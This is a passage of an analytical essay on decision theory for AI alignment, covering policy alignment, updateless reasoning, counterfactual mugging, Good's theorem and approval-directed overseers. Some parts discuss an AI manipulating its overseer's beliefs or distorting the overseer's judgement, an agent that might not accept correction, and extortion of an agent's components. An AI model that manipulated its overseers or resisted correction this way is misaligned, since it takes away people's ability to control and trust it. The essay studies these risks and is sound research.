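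Demski's answer depends on how much Hugh, the human, trusts the AI's judgment. Hugh is judging a rule for every occasion on which the AI is sure a ticket will win, not a single purchase. The rule "buy whenever you are sure a ticket will win" can look good to him even if he has no idea which ticket will win. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and pays $1,000,000. If Hugh thinks the AI is right with probability q when it is sure, the rule is worth 1,000,000q − 2 dollars per ticket to him, so he approves when q is above one in 500,000. If he thinks the AI's certainty is no better than a random guess, he doesn't want it to buy. Demski thinks the AI should respect that, since people don't want an AI to act on beliefs they have good reason to consider unreliable.

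The commenter still found it strange that Hugh could be certain the AI knows the digit of pi and yet want it to pay. An AI that acts on its knowledge of the lottery numbers wins the prize. In the mugging, acting on knowledge of the digit forfeits the reward, because Omega gives $10,000 only to an AI that would pay despite knowing the digit. Demski adds that the case for paying disappears if Hugh himself already believes that Omega will ask for money rather than give it.

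A further objection was that an AI usually does better than a person because it predicts outcomes better, but a policy-aligned AI is not allowed to simply use its own estimates. Demski replies that it can still search through far more plans than a person could, judge them by the person's beliefs, and rely on any algorithm the person trusts more than themselves. The commenter also worried that an AI might change a person's beliefs by explaining its plans, and so manipulate the standard it has to meet. Using the person's beliefs from an earlier date would remove the incentive to do this, but an honest explanation would then count only if those earlier beliefs favoured listening to it.

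### Which beliefs to judge by

Hugh's beliefs may be bad. Demski thinks this matters less than it seems, because a policy can respond to evidence, as the urn example shows. If Hugh could eventually learn almost anything, the policy he favours will already allow for the AI learning it. Incoherent beliefs are a bigger problem. A real person's beliefs probably don't fit any single P_H, so the AI has to decide which are mistakes. Value learners face the same task with preferences, and part of the appeal of policy alignment was to avoid having to do this.

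The AI also needs its own beliefs to estimate P_H and U_H, and those estimates may be wrong. But if it knows that Hugh would strongly object to a plan, it won't go ahead, whereas a sufficiently confident value learner can always conclude that he is objecting irrationally. Demski hopes this would make a policy-aligned agent easier to correct. He doesn't guarantee it, because the agent might come to think that in some cases Hugh would not want it to accept correction.

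Dai doubted that his own beliefs deserved so much authority. He said he might happily change them in many ways if someone gave him the right answers to various philosophical problems. He thought the answer depended on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how much each possible world exists, the AI should use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones, but if they measure how much a person cares about each world, perhaps the AI should adopt that person's probabilities. Demski replied that people who know they are confused will favour a policy of looking for better arguments and acting on them. But he accepts policy alignment only as far as he accepts updateless decision theory, "which is not entirely".

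One commenter proposes a compromise in which the AI uses its own beliefs but asks for clarification whenever its choice differs too much from what policy alignment recommends. This seems sensible for the company's plan, where Hugh can answer within a day, but it doesn't help in Demski's case of disagreement, where the AI has to act at once.

Approving a policy in advance also requires choosing which moment's beliefs to judge it by, and LessWrong's page gives a case where a difference of hours matters. Suppose Omega scans Arthur at noon, tosses the coin at one o'clock and announces the result at two. Before noon, an agent that counts only what its acts cause would commit to paying, because the scan will detect the commitment. At half past twelve, before the toss, it would refuse, because it can no longer change what the scan found. For such an agent, approving the policy before the toss may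 be too late if the scan has already happened.

### How much to forget

An agent that chooses its policy from an earlier standpoint wins more of these games, but it has less knowledge to choose with. In the comments to *Policy Alignment*, Demski says that making an agent updateless enough can solve more or less any decision problem, until the agent knows too little to understand what its policies would do. He suggests human beliefs as the natural place to stop.

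Demski returned to the problem in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). In this version, Omega tosses a coin once and, after it lands tails, asks the agent for $100 every week. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. The calculation is the same each week, so an updateless agent pays forever. After a hundred weeks, it has given up $10,000 because of an outcome it has long known didn't occur. Demski suspects that even readers who would pay the first time will begin to feel foolish if they keep paying.

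He also points out that an agent must have learned that it is dealing with Omega. An agent that can learn about many kinds of world needs a prior that takes many kinds seriously, including silly ones. For example, an agent might start out giving a 50% chance to Earth and 50% to Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update in the usual way everywhere else. If the lizards pay more than $4,950, the agent refuses Omega on Earth even though it can see that there are no lizards, because it judges policies by what it believed before it looked.

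One remedy Demski considers is for the agent to update late. It always judges policies by the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward. The agent can still pay Omega after a fresh toss, but it eventually treats each old toss as settled and stops paying for it. Hugh could do something similar by putting an expiry date on every policy he approves. In another approach, the possible worlds bargain over how much weight each gets, so a world that demands too much, as Lizard World does, loses influence. Demski presents this approach as a rough idea.

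Demski has an imaginary critic raise the main objection, that an agent that expects to update later has a reason to rewrite itself now so that it won't. He answers that he knows of no proof that updateless agents would keep their own decision rule either, and that one with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results on when several versions of the theory preserve themselves. Dai has his own doubts, and titled a 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*.

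### Policies too large to read

The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose an agent takes one of two actions at each step and, at every step after the first, makes one of two observations before acting. Over three steps, it could face 7 different sequences of observations, including the empty sequence before its first action, which makes 2⁷ = 128 policies. Over five steps there are about two billion policies, and over ten steps the number has 308 digits. *UDT1.01* gives the count as roughly |A| raised to the power |O|ⁿ, for |A| actions, |O| observations and n steps.

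Backward induction avoids the need to compare every whole policy when each choice affects only what comes after it. Over ten steps, an overseer then compares two actions at each of 1,023 points. This method fails when others respond to the policy as a whole. Diffractor notes that in the worst case, the environment gives a good outcome to exactly one policy and a terrible outcome to all the rest. The theory also assumes that the agent's prior already specifies how every predictor would respond to every policy, and doesn't explain where that information comes from.

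In practice, Hugh would approve a short description of a policy, such as a page of instructions or a computer program. Demski expects that an AI would have to choose among such descriptions. But a program can do things that its reader doesn't foresee, and the AI's evidence may include long streams of data that mean nothing to a human. Demski says it is unclear what it would mean to represent such a policy to a person correctly. The company's policy is easy to approve because it has only a few branches, which suggests that advance approval suits a limited project better than everything an AI might ever do.

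### Policies that can be revised

A policy approved in advance is bound to leave something out. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) considers an agent that discovers a possibility it had never thought of. A closed-minded agent keeps following its policy. An open-minded agent works out what it should have believed at the start if it had thought of the possibility. It then considers the policies consistent with what it has already done and switches to the one that is best by those beliefs. If Arthur discovers a new danger in summer, he moves to the new system anyway if he is closed-minded. If he is open-minded, he does what Hugh should have approved in spring with that danger in mind. An open-minded Arthur can still pay Omega after an unlucky toss, because the policy already allowed for both results.

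The post illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve and both crash if both dare. Alice's opponent moves first and can predict her perfectly. She gets 10 for daring when the other player swerves, 0 for swerving when the other player dares, and −90 for a crash. At first she knows only of normal opponents, who swerve if they foresee that she will always dare, so she adopts that policy and expects to get 10. Then her opponent dares, and she realizes for the first time that some opponents are crazy and dare no matter what. If she thinks she should have given a crazy opponent a probability of p from the start, always daring was worth 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p, and a policy of swerving against a player who dares was worth 0. So an open-minded Alice swerves when p is above 10%.

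A normal opponent who foresees this will dare in order to make Alice think of crazy opponents and back down. Similarly, a supplier could hint in summer at dangers that nobody had considered in spring. The post shows that no rule can, in every such game, both be best by the agent's revised beliefs and protect the agent from this kind of exploitation. It favours the open-minded agent, even though others can sometimes exploit such an agent. The post was written out of concern that AI systems may rush to commit themselves before their rivals do, when they have thought of very little.

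Demski defends revisable policies with another thought experiment. Researchers know the correct human utility function and have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates. They can't tell which is right, but the AI could find out. If it gave both candidates equal weight forever, it might do something catastrophic by the correct one, so it should learn which is right and change its prior to match. Demski thinks people are in much the same position with their own beliefs, since they are still working out which ones they endorse. A commenter on the same post, who had worked on the open-minded approach, gives two grounds for revising a prior: becoming aware of new possibilities, and reflecting on the principles for setting priors.

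Neither post gives a complete rule for deciding what an agent should revise and what it should hold fixed. An open-minded Arthur would have to judge what Hugh should have believed in spring, and Hugh may have his own opinion about that by summer.

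## The view that the later judgement should stand

Another view is that Hugh's rating when a step falls due should settle whether Arthur takes it, even if Hugh approved a plan in spring that included the step. Two arguments support tolerating the inconsistency this allows. The first is that Hugh knows more in summer than he did in spring. The second comes from Christiano, who thinks an agent that defers to people can start out with mistaken ideas about how to make decisions, because people can correct those ideas.

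### Why it usually pays to learn first

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who updates on free information before choosing can expect to do at least as well as if they had chosen without it. This expectation is based on their beliefs before they receive the information. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

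Let e_k be the possible answers to some question, and EU(a | e_k) the expected utility of act a for someone who has learned e_k. Deciding now is worth

max_a Σ_k P(e_k) · EU(a | e_k)

and learning the answer first is worth

Σ_k P(e_k) · max_a EU(a | e_k)

The first formula uses a single act for every answer, while the second lets the chooser pick the best act for each answer, even if that is the same act every time. The second total is therefore at least as large as the first, and it is larger if there is any chance the answer would change the decision.

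Suppose the company has already shut off part of its old system. If Hugh has to decide before the supplier quotes a price, he can approve moving whatever the price, which is worth 61, or restoring the old part whatever the price, which is worth −10. If he waits for the quote, he can move if the price is low and restore if it is high, which is worth 67. The extra 6 comes from the 30% chance of a high price, in which case restoring is worth 20 more than moving.

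Hugh doesn't have to learn a fact for certain for the theorem to apply. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends it to uncertain evidence, and Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* shows that it holds even for someone who only sits and thinks, as long as they regard the coming change in their beliefs as learning. To test whether he does, Hugh can ask himself in spring how likely the new system is to work, supposing that by summer he will put the chance at 90%. His answer will be 90% if he trusts his summer self, but lower if he expects a salesman to have talked him round, in which case the theorem gives him no reason to wait.

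This is a good argument against holding Hugh to a plan that ignored the price or overlooked a danger. It is a weaker defence of dynamic inconsistency. Hugh isn't being inconsistent if his values stay the same and the theorem's assumptions hold. If he refuses the move because its cost is now close, his refusal isn't based on new information.

### Where the theorem fails

One assumption Skyrms lists is that finding something out does not change the situation or the available acts. He illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is. Pruss (2026) imagines someone who may bet tomorrow that a car has more than ten gallons of fuel. Starting the car to read the gauge burns fuel, which could hurt the bet more than the reading helps.

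The chooser must also be sure that they will update properly and then pick the best act. Skyrms gives the counterexample of a compulsive loser, who learns correctly and then chooses the worst option.

The theorem also depends on how the chooser values acts. Skyrms shows that it fails for evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a second one, which visibly holds a thousand dollars. A predictor puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if she expects the player to take it alone. An evidential reasoner who peeked into the opaque box would take both boxes, whatever was in it. Peeking is therefore evidence that the box is empty, so they decline to look.

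Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that causal decision theory has exceptions too. In one of them, a predictor has put $1 in a black box if she foresaw that the player would check whether it was raining, and $2 in a white box if she foresaw that they wouldn't. The player thinks both predictions are equally likely. A player who doesn't check takes the white box and expects $1. A player who checks becomes confident that the predictor foresaw it and takes the black box, whose expected value before checking was only 50 cents. Ahmed and Salow propose in *Don't Look Now* that people should instead make their act depend on the answer to a question, and look first only when looking is a way to do that.

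In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks for $100, and on heads it gives $10,000 only to those who would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 in expectation. Hugh loses that expected gain if he waits to learn the result and then rates his options by what he knows.

Good's formula gives the wrong answer here. It assumes that Hugh, once he knows how the coin landed, gets the best result for that side. He would get $10,000 by approving payment after heads and $0 by refusing after tails, for an average of $5,000. But approving payment after heads is not the same act as approving it before the toss, because after heads there is nothing to pay and the reward depends on what Hugh would have approved after tails. The theorem applies only if the available acts stay the same, and here they change.

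Wheeler reports in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* that people who defend the value of free information usually trace apparent exceptions to a hidden cost of learning. The lost reward could count as such a cost, but seeing the coin does no harm by itself. If Hugh saw tails and approved payment anyway, he would keep the whole $4,950. He loses it because, after seeing tails, he considers only what can still happen. So being better informed after the toss doesn't justify refusing to pay, and philosophers who would refuse need another argument.

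### The case for refusing to pay

LessWrong's old wiki page on *Counterfactual Mugging* lists causal and evidential decision theory among the theories under which an agent refuses to pay. Once the coin has landed tails, paying can't cause Omega to hand over the $10,000, and it isn't evidence that Omega will.

Schwarz defends this way of choosing more fully in *On Functional Decision Theory*, although he discusses blackmail instead of Omega's coin. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and knows that nothing like this will ever happen again. *Functional Decision Theory* recommends refusing. Even after receiving the threat, its agent evaluates refusal by imagining a world in which the threat never came. Schwarz finds this insane, because never having been blackmailed is no longer an option. The same objection applies to Omega's coin, since the $10,000 is no longer an option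 after tails.

Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. The stronger argument for choosing by policy is that agents who do so end up richer. He replies that this depends on which agents are compared. Among people who have received a threat, those who pay do better, and among people who have seen tails, those who refuse are $100 better off. Agents who choose by policy do better only if the comparison includes the situations that agents get into because of how they decide. Schwarz accepts that comparison for an engineer choosing what to build, but the engineer still has to know which situations the agent will face.

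He makes this point with an example in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. A demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if she finds that the player would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, which gives $1,000 to players who would have taken one box in the original and $1,001,000 to the others. A reader objected that people reward trustworthy partners all the time, while demons like this are rare. Schwarz answered that real people care about much more than money, including integrity and their reputation.

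That answer fits his account of why some people are hard to exploit. They may have different values rather than a different theory of choice. A man too proud to give in would rather be ruined than pay, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves him alone. Likewise, if Hugh cared enough about keeping his word, he would pay the driver who rescued him from the desert. But he has promised Omega nothing, so caring about his word gives him no reason to pay after tails.

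Schwarz agrees that anyone who knows about Newcomb's problem in advance should bind themselves to take one box if they can. But a bound person makes no decision when the time comes and only carries out the plan. Soares and Fallenstein object that causal decision theory recommends paying a blackmailer while also recommending building agents that refuse. On Schwarz's account the two recommendations are compatible, because the first is about what to choose and the second is about what to build.

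In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni suspects that people often mistake an intention for a commitment. If they could still have decided otherwise, they may not get the benefits of commitment. Arthur was under no commitment before Omega's toss, because he hears of the game only afterwards. DiGiovanni also objects to arguments that appeal to an earlier self who never existed. That objection applies when Omega uses a digit of pi that Arthur has always known.

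The philosopher Brian Hedden has a more general theory that fits well with refusing. Lenman explains in *Reasons without Humans* that Hedden thinks every requirement of rationality applies at a single time, and that people should treat their own past and future attitudes as they treat other people's. If Hugh accepted this, he would give his spring opinion no more authority than a colleague's. But some sequences of choices look irrational even though no single choice breaks an obvious rule. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* gives the example of someone who trades a banana for an apple, trades back, and is worse off as a result.

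Refusing is harder to defend in a symmetrical version of Omega's game. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 whatever happens, and someone who always refuses gains nothing. So considering only the effects of the present choice can leave a person poorer even in the actual world. This doesn't oblige anyone to pay in the original game, where someone who pays after tails is $100 poorer. Refusing after the toss is therefore easier to defend than building an agent in advance that will refuse.

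### An agent that can start out wrong

Christiano's argument doesn't depend on which answer to Omega is right. As he points out in *Abstract approval-direction*, the builders of an approval-directed agent don't have to commit to a decision theory or a prior, or even to the idea that a utility function can represent what people value. If their best guess about decision theory would lead to a recognisably repugnant action, the overseer will rate it badly and the agent won't take it.

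An agent that pursues a goal has more trouble recovering from a bad start. In a discussion of Eliezer Yudkowsky's approach to alignment, Christiano observed that many decision theories and priors are reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent using one would choose to keep it. Suppose an agent believes, for no good reason, that a distant digit of pi has a 90% chance of being even. Before anyone calculates the digit, someone offers the agent a bet that pays $100 if it is even and loses $110 if it is odd. The agent values the bet at 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 = $79. A successor that sensibly put the chance at 50% would value the bet at −$5 and decline it. By the agent's own odds, switching to 50% would mean giving up an expected gain of $79, so it keeps its 90% estimate.

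Arthur could start with the same bad odds, but once Hugh noticed them, he would rate the bet badly and approve a correction. Arthur also wouldn't try to make future AI systems share its odds, because it defers to Hugh about that too. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's agent ends up with the right settings only if it starts with them, whereas his own reaches them by deferring to humans. He calls this a central advantage of his approach and thinks no one has given a strong response to it.

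Christiano extends the argument to Arthur's internal workings. Arthur might use a faulty theory to search for highly rated actions, but this would cause lasting harm only if an error led to irreversible trouble while Arthur was choosing a single action. Christiano thinks this is mostly implausible. The one possible case he gives is an outsider extorting Arthur's memory manager into forgetting a critical fact, by running many copies of it in settings that reward forgetting. He doesn't take extortion of the whole agent too seriously, and he worries even less about this version.

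So Hugh has a reason to keep step two open even if he will know no more about it in summer. If he binds Arthur to a policy in spring, he also binds Arthur to any mistakes about decision-making that went into the policy.

### When the correction may come too late

An opportunity to commit may pass before anyone corrects Arthur. Suppose other firms' agents agree in March to cooperate with every agent that signs up that month, and Hugh realises only in June that Arthur should have joined. Arthur can make commitments while deferring to Hugh, but Hugh has to see their value in time to approve them. Agents that choose whole policies also depend on foresight. As *Embedded Agency* notes, updateless decision theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

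Some steps can't be undone. If Hugh approves deleting the only copy of the company's records, he can't recover them in summer, even if his judgement is better by then. Christiano's argument about internal errors applies to the time it takes to choose one action, and it is weaker for longer actions.

Others may also exploit an agent they know will change course. Once the company has shut off part of its old system, restoring it is worth −10 to Hugh. A supplier who had promised the low price could then raise it until moving was worth only −9 to Hugh instead of 100. In spring, Hugh might have planned to restore the old part after any such rise, but in summer he would approve the move, because −9 is better than −10. A supplier who can foresee this will raise the price, and if Hugh foresees it too, he won't start. He could protect himself by binding Arthur to the spring plan. Schwarz's point about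 values suggests another defence, since if Hugh resented the rise strongly enough, he would refuse to pay it even without binding Arthur.

The overseers may not solve the philosophical problem in time. Engineers can test a technical idea by experiment, but no experiment shows whether to pay Omega, so AI might speed up technology much more than philosophy. Christiano prefers to train agents on real ratings, which leaves the overseer perhaps a week to think with the help of existing AI systems. He considers it a big open question whether that is enough to judge an AI's decisions well. He also warns that an agent searching for high ratings could find actions that distort an overseer's judgement as soon as the overseer looks at them. Because Arthur inherits its stability from Hugh, if Hugh's judgement were distorted in this way, he might not approve of anything that would correct it. AI systems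 could help Hugh with the philosophy, but he would still have to judge whether their help was good.

Christiano sees some merit in the worry that a wrong decision theory could do harm before anyone replaces it. People have already found surprising possibilities, such as blackmail by future superintelligences, and there may be more. But he considers these risks separate from the development of AI, because humans could mishandle them about as badly without an approval-directed agent. He thinks the risks seem as urgent as some researchers believe only if decisions about AI amount to long-term commitments.

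This is a good answer to the charge that deference creates the risks, but an agent could still make them more pressing. Outsiders with a copy of Arthur could test how it responds to threats, and Arthur may act so quickly that one mistake does great damage before Hugh notices. Even so, Hugh needs the right theory only before the first step where a mistake would be irreversible, while the builders of a goal-directed agent need it before they switch the agent on, if the agent will keep whatever theory it starts with.

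### Stopping a plan that has already begun

Keeping every step open to refusal also lets Hugh stop a bad plan after it has begun. *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that believes it could serve its user better by continuing, but the user has firmly told it to shut down. The agent shuts down if the user would rate that action highest. The user might make exceptions for extreme cases where the agent has good information, but the agent can't make them on its own authority. Christiano concedes that this doesn't explain how a reasoner should doubt itself, since the agent is cautious only because its overseer is.

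Hugh can weigh this benefit against the harm he may do by changing his mind. The company's plan to move only at the low price is worth 67 in spring. Let d be the chance that, by summer, Hugh discovers an unlisted danger that makes moving worth −500. Let m be the chance that, if there is no such danger, he restores the old part anyway because the cost of moving is now close.

If the plan binds Arthur and the danger appears, the result is worth 0.7 × (−500) + 0.3 × (−10) = −353 on average. A Hugh who can stop the plan loses only 10. Without the danger, however, his freedom to stop costs an average of 77m, because each needless refusal leaves him at −10 instead of 67. Keeping that freedom is better when

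343d > 77m(1 − d)

If Hugh would refuse needlessly one time in five, he should keep the freedom to stop whenever the chance of an unlisted danger is above about 4.3%.

Nobody can measure that chance precisely, because it concerns dangers that no one has thought of. It is probably higher when the plan is new and the agent unfamiliar than when a company replaces its computers for the third time. The calculation also assumes that Hugh recognises the danger and can restore the old part cheaply. If restoring it would also cost 500, he would gain nothing from being able to stop. An overseer who intends to rely on later refusals should therefore ask, before approving step one, how much it would cost to stop straight after it.

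## Whether step-by-step approval already requires updateless reasoning

Hugh can keep every step open to refusal and still have Arthur pay Omega after a losing toss. He only has to rate paying above refusing when Omega asks. It is less clear whether this makes the pair updateless, because the claim that step-by-step approval requires updateless reasoning could mean three things:

1. Arthur must reason updatelessly, choosing what the best policy prescribes by the beliefs it held before the toss.
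2. Hugh must reason updatelessly when he rates Arthur's actions.
3. Hugh and Arthur together must behave as updateless reasoning would recommend, whatever leads them to do so.

### One losing toss

The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for $100. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate paying and refusing, and takes the higher-rated action. If Hugh considers only what can still happen, paying scores −$100 and refusing scores $0, so Arthur refuses. If Hugh still gives heads its original weight of one half, a policy of paying scores $4,950 and a policy of refusing scores $0, so Arthur pays.

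Arthur does the same thing in both cases. It knows the coin landed tails, gives no weight to heads, and doesn't need to understand why Hugh would want to pay. A program that looked up Hugh's ratings in a table would do just as well. So Arthur doesn't need updateless reasoning of its own, but only because the requirement now applies to Hugh's ratings.

Christiano's instructions to Hugh don't meet that requirement. He wants Hugh to give the top rating to the action that was best *ex ante*, meaning best given what Arthur could know when it acted, and by then Arthur knows about the tails. In the plain-English version of his proposal on Arbital, Arthur asks what Hugh would say if he "understood the current situation", so the imagined Hugh knows about the tails too.

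Engineers could instead have Arthur predict how Hugh would have rated paying on tails if someone had described the game to him before the toss. Even a Hugh who updates in the usual way would answer $4,950, because heads would still be possible. Arthur would then pay, although neither of them reasons updatelessly. The engineers would have built updatelessness into the definition of approval, much as Demski does in *Policy Alignment* when he judges a robot's actions by what the human believes without the robot's evidence. But they would have to specify which facts the imagined Hugh should not know in each situation Arthur might meet.

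### When the agent's own theory matters

Christiano suggested, without proof, that the overseer's decision theory would prevail over the agent's. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) proves this for causal and evidential decision theory, provided that the overseer judges by the action alone.

Suppose Arthur faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. Hugh sees which boxes Arthur takes but not the money, and treats the choice as evidence of what the predictor did. He values taking one box at 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000 and taking both at 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $101,000. Arthur takes one box whichever decision theory it uses, because Hugh's rating depends only on Arthur's action.

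If Hugh rates Arthur by the amount of money he sees afterward, Hugh's own decision theory no longer affects the rating. Under evidential decision theory, Arthur expects a higher rating from taking one box, whereas under causal decision theory it takes both, because its choice can't change what is already in the boxes and the second box adds $1,000.

Oesterheld sets aside cases where the best policy in advance differs from the best action at the time, but the same pattern seems to hold for Omega's coin toss. The table compares an Arthur that follows Christiano's rule with an updateless Arthur that picks the policy with the best average rating across both outcomes.

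| What Hugh rates | Arthur following Christiano's rule | Updateless Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| The action, by what can still happen | Refuses | Refuses |
| The action, by his beliefs before the toss | Pays | Pays |
| The money he sees afterwards | Refuses | Pays |

If Hugh rates only the money he sees, Arthur itself has to give weight to the heads outcome, or it won't pay. So the agent does need updateless reasoning if its overseer wants it to pay but rewards only results.

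Christiano had a different design in mind. In a comment Oesterheld cites, he seems to treat it as crucial that the overseer looks only at the action and not at its consequences. An overseer who wants his own decision theory to determine what the agent does should therefore rate each action before he learns anything new about the world. These ratings will be less accurate, and the agent may learn more slowly. Hindsight ratings, which Christiano allows when the agent learns from examples, can make the agent's own decision theory matter again.

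### Predicting Arthur means predicting Hugh

Arthur acts on Hugh's ratings, so Omega can predict Arthur only by predicting Hugh, or at least Arthur's estimate of Hugh. If Omega can do neither, it will give Arthur the $10,000 on heads equally often whether or not Hugh would have approved payment on tails. A policy of paying then gains nothing on heads and loses $100 on tails, so it is worth an average of $50 less per toss than a policy of refusing, and even a perfectly updateless Hugh should refuse.

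Omega could probably predict Arthur's estimate by running a copy of Arthur. But Christiano also wants Arthur to consult the real Hugh sometimes when the stakes are high, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Omega would then have to predict what Hugh himself will say that day. This would make Hugh a harder target for a blackmailer who threatens only people sure to pay, but he could also lose rewards that go only to people others can rely on.

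### What different plans need

For most plans, an updateless Hugh and an ordinary one give the same answers. Suppose the company has shut off part of its old system and the supplier has quoted the high price. Moving is worth −30 and restoring the old part −10, so an ordinary Hugh restores it. An updateless Hugh still gives the high price its spring probability of 30%, so he compares 0.3 × (−30) = −9 with 0.3 × (−10) = −3. He also adds the value he expects at the low price, but this is the same for both options, so he restores the old part too. If Hugh is coherent and his choices affect only what comes after them, he doesn't need updateless reasoning.

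If Hugh's ratings drift, he needs a forecast or a commitment. When he refuses the move because he halves the value of everything that isn't immediate, updating isn't the problem. He learned nothing between spring and summer, so he would still rate the move at −1 with his spring beliefs, and would approve it only if he also went back to his spring values.

Updateless reasoning matters when the payoff in one situation depends on what Hugh would approve in another. If the supplier reserves the low price for customers who would also have paid the high one, what Hugh would approve at the high price affects his chance of being offered the low one. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study learning algorithms in settings like this, where rewards depend directly on the agent's policy.

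Even here, Hugh doesn't need updateless reasoning if he knows about the supplier in spring, because he can bind Arthur to move at either price. He does need it, or something with the same effect, if he first learns of the game after the price or the coin toss has turned out badly for him.

### Evaluating policies without being updateless

Someone can judge whole policies and still update on everything they know. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, held in 2021, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI separated three questions: whether an agent should think of itself as an algorithm or as a physical object, whether it should judge options by what they cause or by what they are evidence for, and whether it should be updateless.

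Demski added that an agent that sees itself as an algorithm might act as if it controlled all its copies, or as if it controlled its whole policy. He thought someone could understand control over copies, and so solve Newcomb's problem, but still be confused by the version in which both boxes are transparent. In that version, the predictor's decision depends on the player's policy, specifically on what the player would do on seeing a full box. According to Demski, timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010, included control over both copies and policies but was not updateless.

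Hugh's ratings show the difference. In the ride-to-town case, a driver rescues him from the desert only if he would pay $100 on arrival.

| How Hugh rates paying and refusing | In town after the rescue | After tails |
|---|---|---|
| By the later effects of the act | Refuse (−$100 against $0) | Refuse (−$100 against $0) |
| As policies, by what he now knows | Pay ($999,900 against $0) | Refuse (−$100 against $0) |
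| As policies, by what he believed before | Pay ($999,900 against $0) | Pay ($4,950 against $0) |

Hugh can therefore approve paying the driver without being updateless, as long as he judges policies instead of single acts.

Demski said that basically everyone who had thought about it a lot agreed that people control the policy of agents who sufficiently resemble them, but Schwarz has also thought about it a lot and disagrees. Demski was less sure about updatelessness, which he counted among the "live debates". He asked which prior an updateless agent should use and how much information it should ignore. He also wondered whether realistic agents have a prior at all, or only "a sequence of semi-coherent belief states". The latter describes Hugh well, since he probably had no opinion about Omega in spring.

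Demski considered it reasonable to think that updatelessness is doomed and that people must find other ways to pay in counterfactual mugging, and at times he had thought so himself. Someone with this view wants Hugh and Arthur to act as updateless reasoning recommends, but doesn't expect either of them to reason that way. Hugh might instead approve payment because he follows a rule written by someone he trusts, or because he takes pride in being reliable.

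Garrabrant gave a reason to look for such substitutes. He partly believed an ideal reasoner would be updateless, but he thought naively pretending to be an ideal reasoner leads to catastrophe. He also said people might prefer to build tools that are not updateless. Arthur could be such a tool, and Hugh can still have it pay Omega if he rates only its actions.

### Cooperation with a past self

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, a post from July 2026, proposes a substitute of this kind. Its example is a blackmailer who demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret, and makes the threat only if he predicts payment. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing. The post therefore suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It calls this the "great commitment" and describes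 keeping it as loyalty to one's past self.

On this account, Hugh can rate paying Omega highest because he would have committed to it before the toss, even if he doesn't believe that paying is rational and admits that it loses $100 for nothing. The post describes commitment theory as the study of "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational". As evidence that people can do this, the author notes that telling yourself in the evening to get up early can work even if you don't feel like it in the morning.

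The great commitment could also help when Hugh's ratings drift, whereas updateless reasoning about his beliefs does not. In spring he would have bound himself to finish replacing the computer system, so in summer he would approve the move out of loyalty. But he would be just as loyal to an earlier self who was less wise. If a colleague takes over the ratings, she never made the commitment herself, so she would need some other reason to honour it.

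The scope of the great commitment is also unclear, and the post leaves much of it to later research. One reader asked whether they had just committed to demanding $9 whenever two people have to split $10. If both people had made that commitment, they would demand $18 in total and get nothing.

The post's hardest case, Bomb*, adapts an example by the philosopher Will MacAskill. Someone who is alone in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. Omega, now long dead, put a real bomb in the left-hand box only if he predicted that the person would see it and take the right-hand box instead. His predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. In advance, a policy of taking the left-hand box almost certainly saves hours of cleaning, at a tiny risk of burning to death. Someone who has made the great commitment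 and then sees a real bomb in the left-hand box still takes that box and dies.

The author thinks it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep so demanding a commitment. Christiano's design assumes an overseer who wouldn't, since part of the argument for the design is that Hugh, the overseer, will reject any action he finds repugnant, even if a decision theory recommends it. If Hugh had made the great commitment, he would have to give up that safeguard wherever the commitment applied.

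### A commitment nobody had the chance to make

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a follow-up by the same author later that month, describes an AI that receives a blackmail threat as soon as it exists, before it has had time to change itself or commit to anything. The AI would have done better as the kind of agent that refuses, but that gives it no obvious reason to refuse now. The author considers this the only kind of case where functional decision theory and an ordinary view of the world really conflict.

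The author sees three broad ways to justify refusing, each of which depends on a claim about what exists. Perhaps there are other branches of reality, and refusing here prevents the threat there. Perhaps refusing makes it true that the threat never happened. Or perhaps the AI is the abstract computation that the blackmailer reasoned about, rather than the machine that received the threat. The author is sympathetic to such claims but thinks most people would not accept them straight away.

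Arthur would be in a better position than that AI because its choices depend on Hugh, who does have a past. If Hugh committed years ago to rate refusing above giving in, Arthur will refuse even if it started running this morning. A blackmailer who can predict this has no reason to threaten Arthur.

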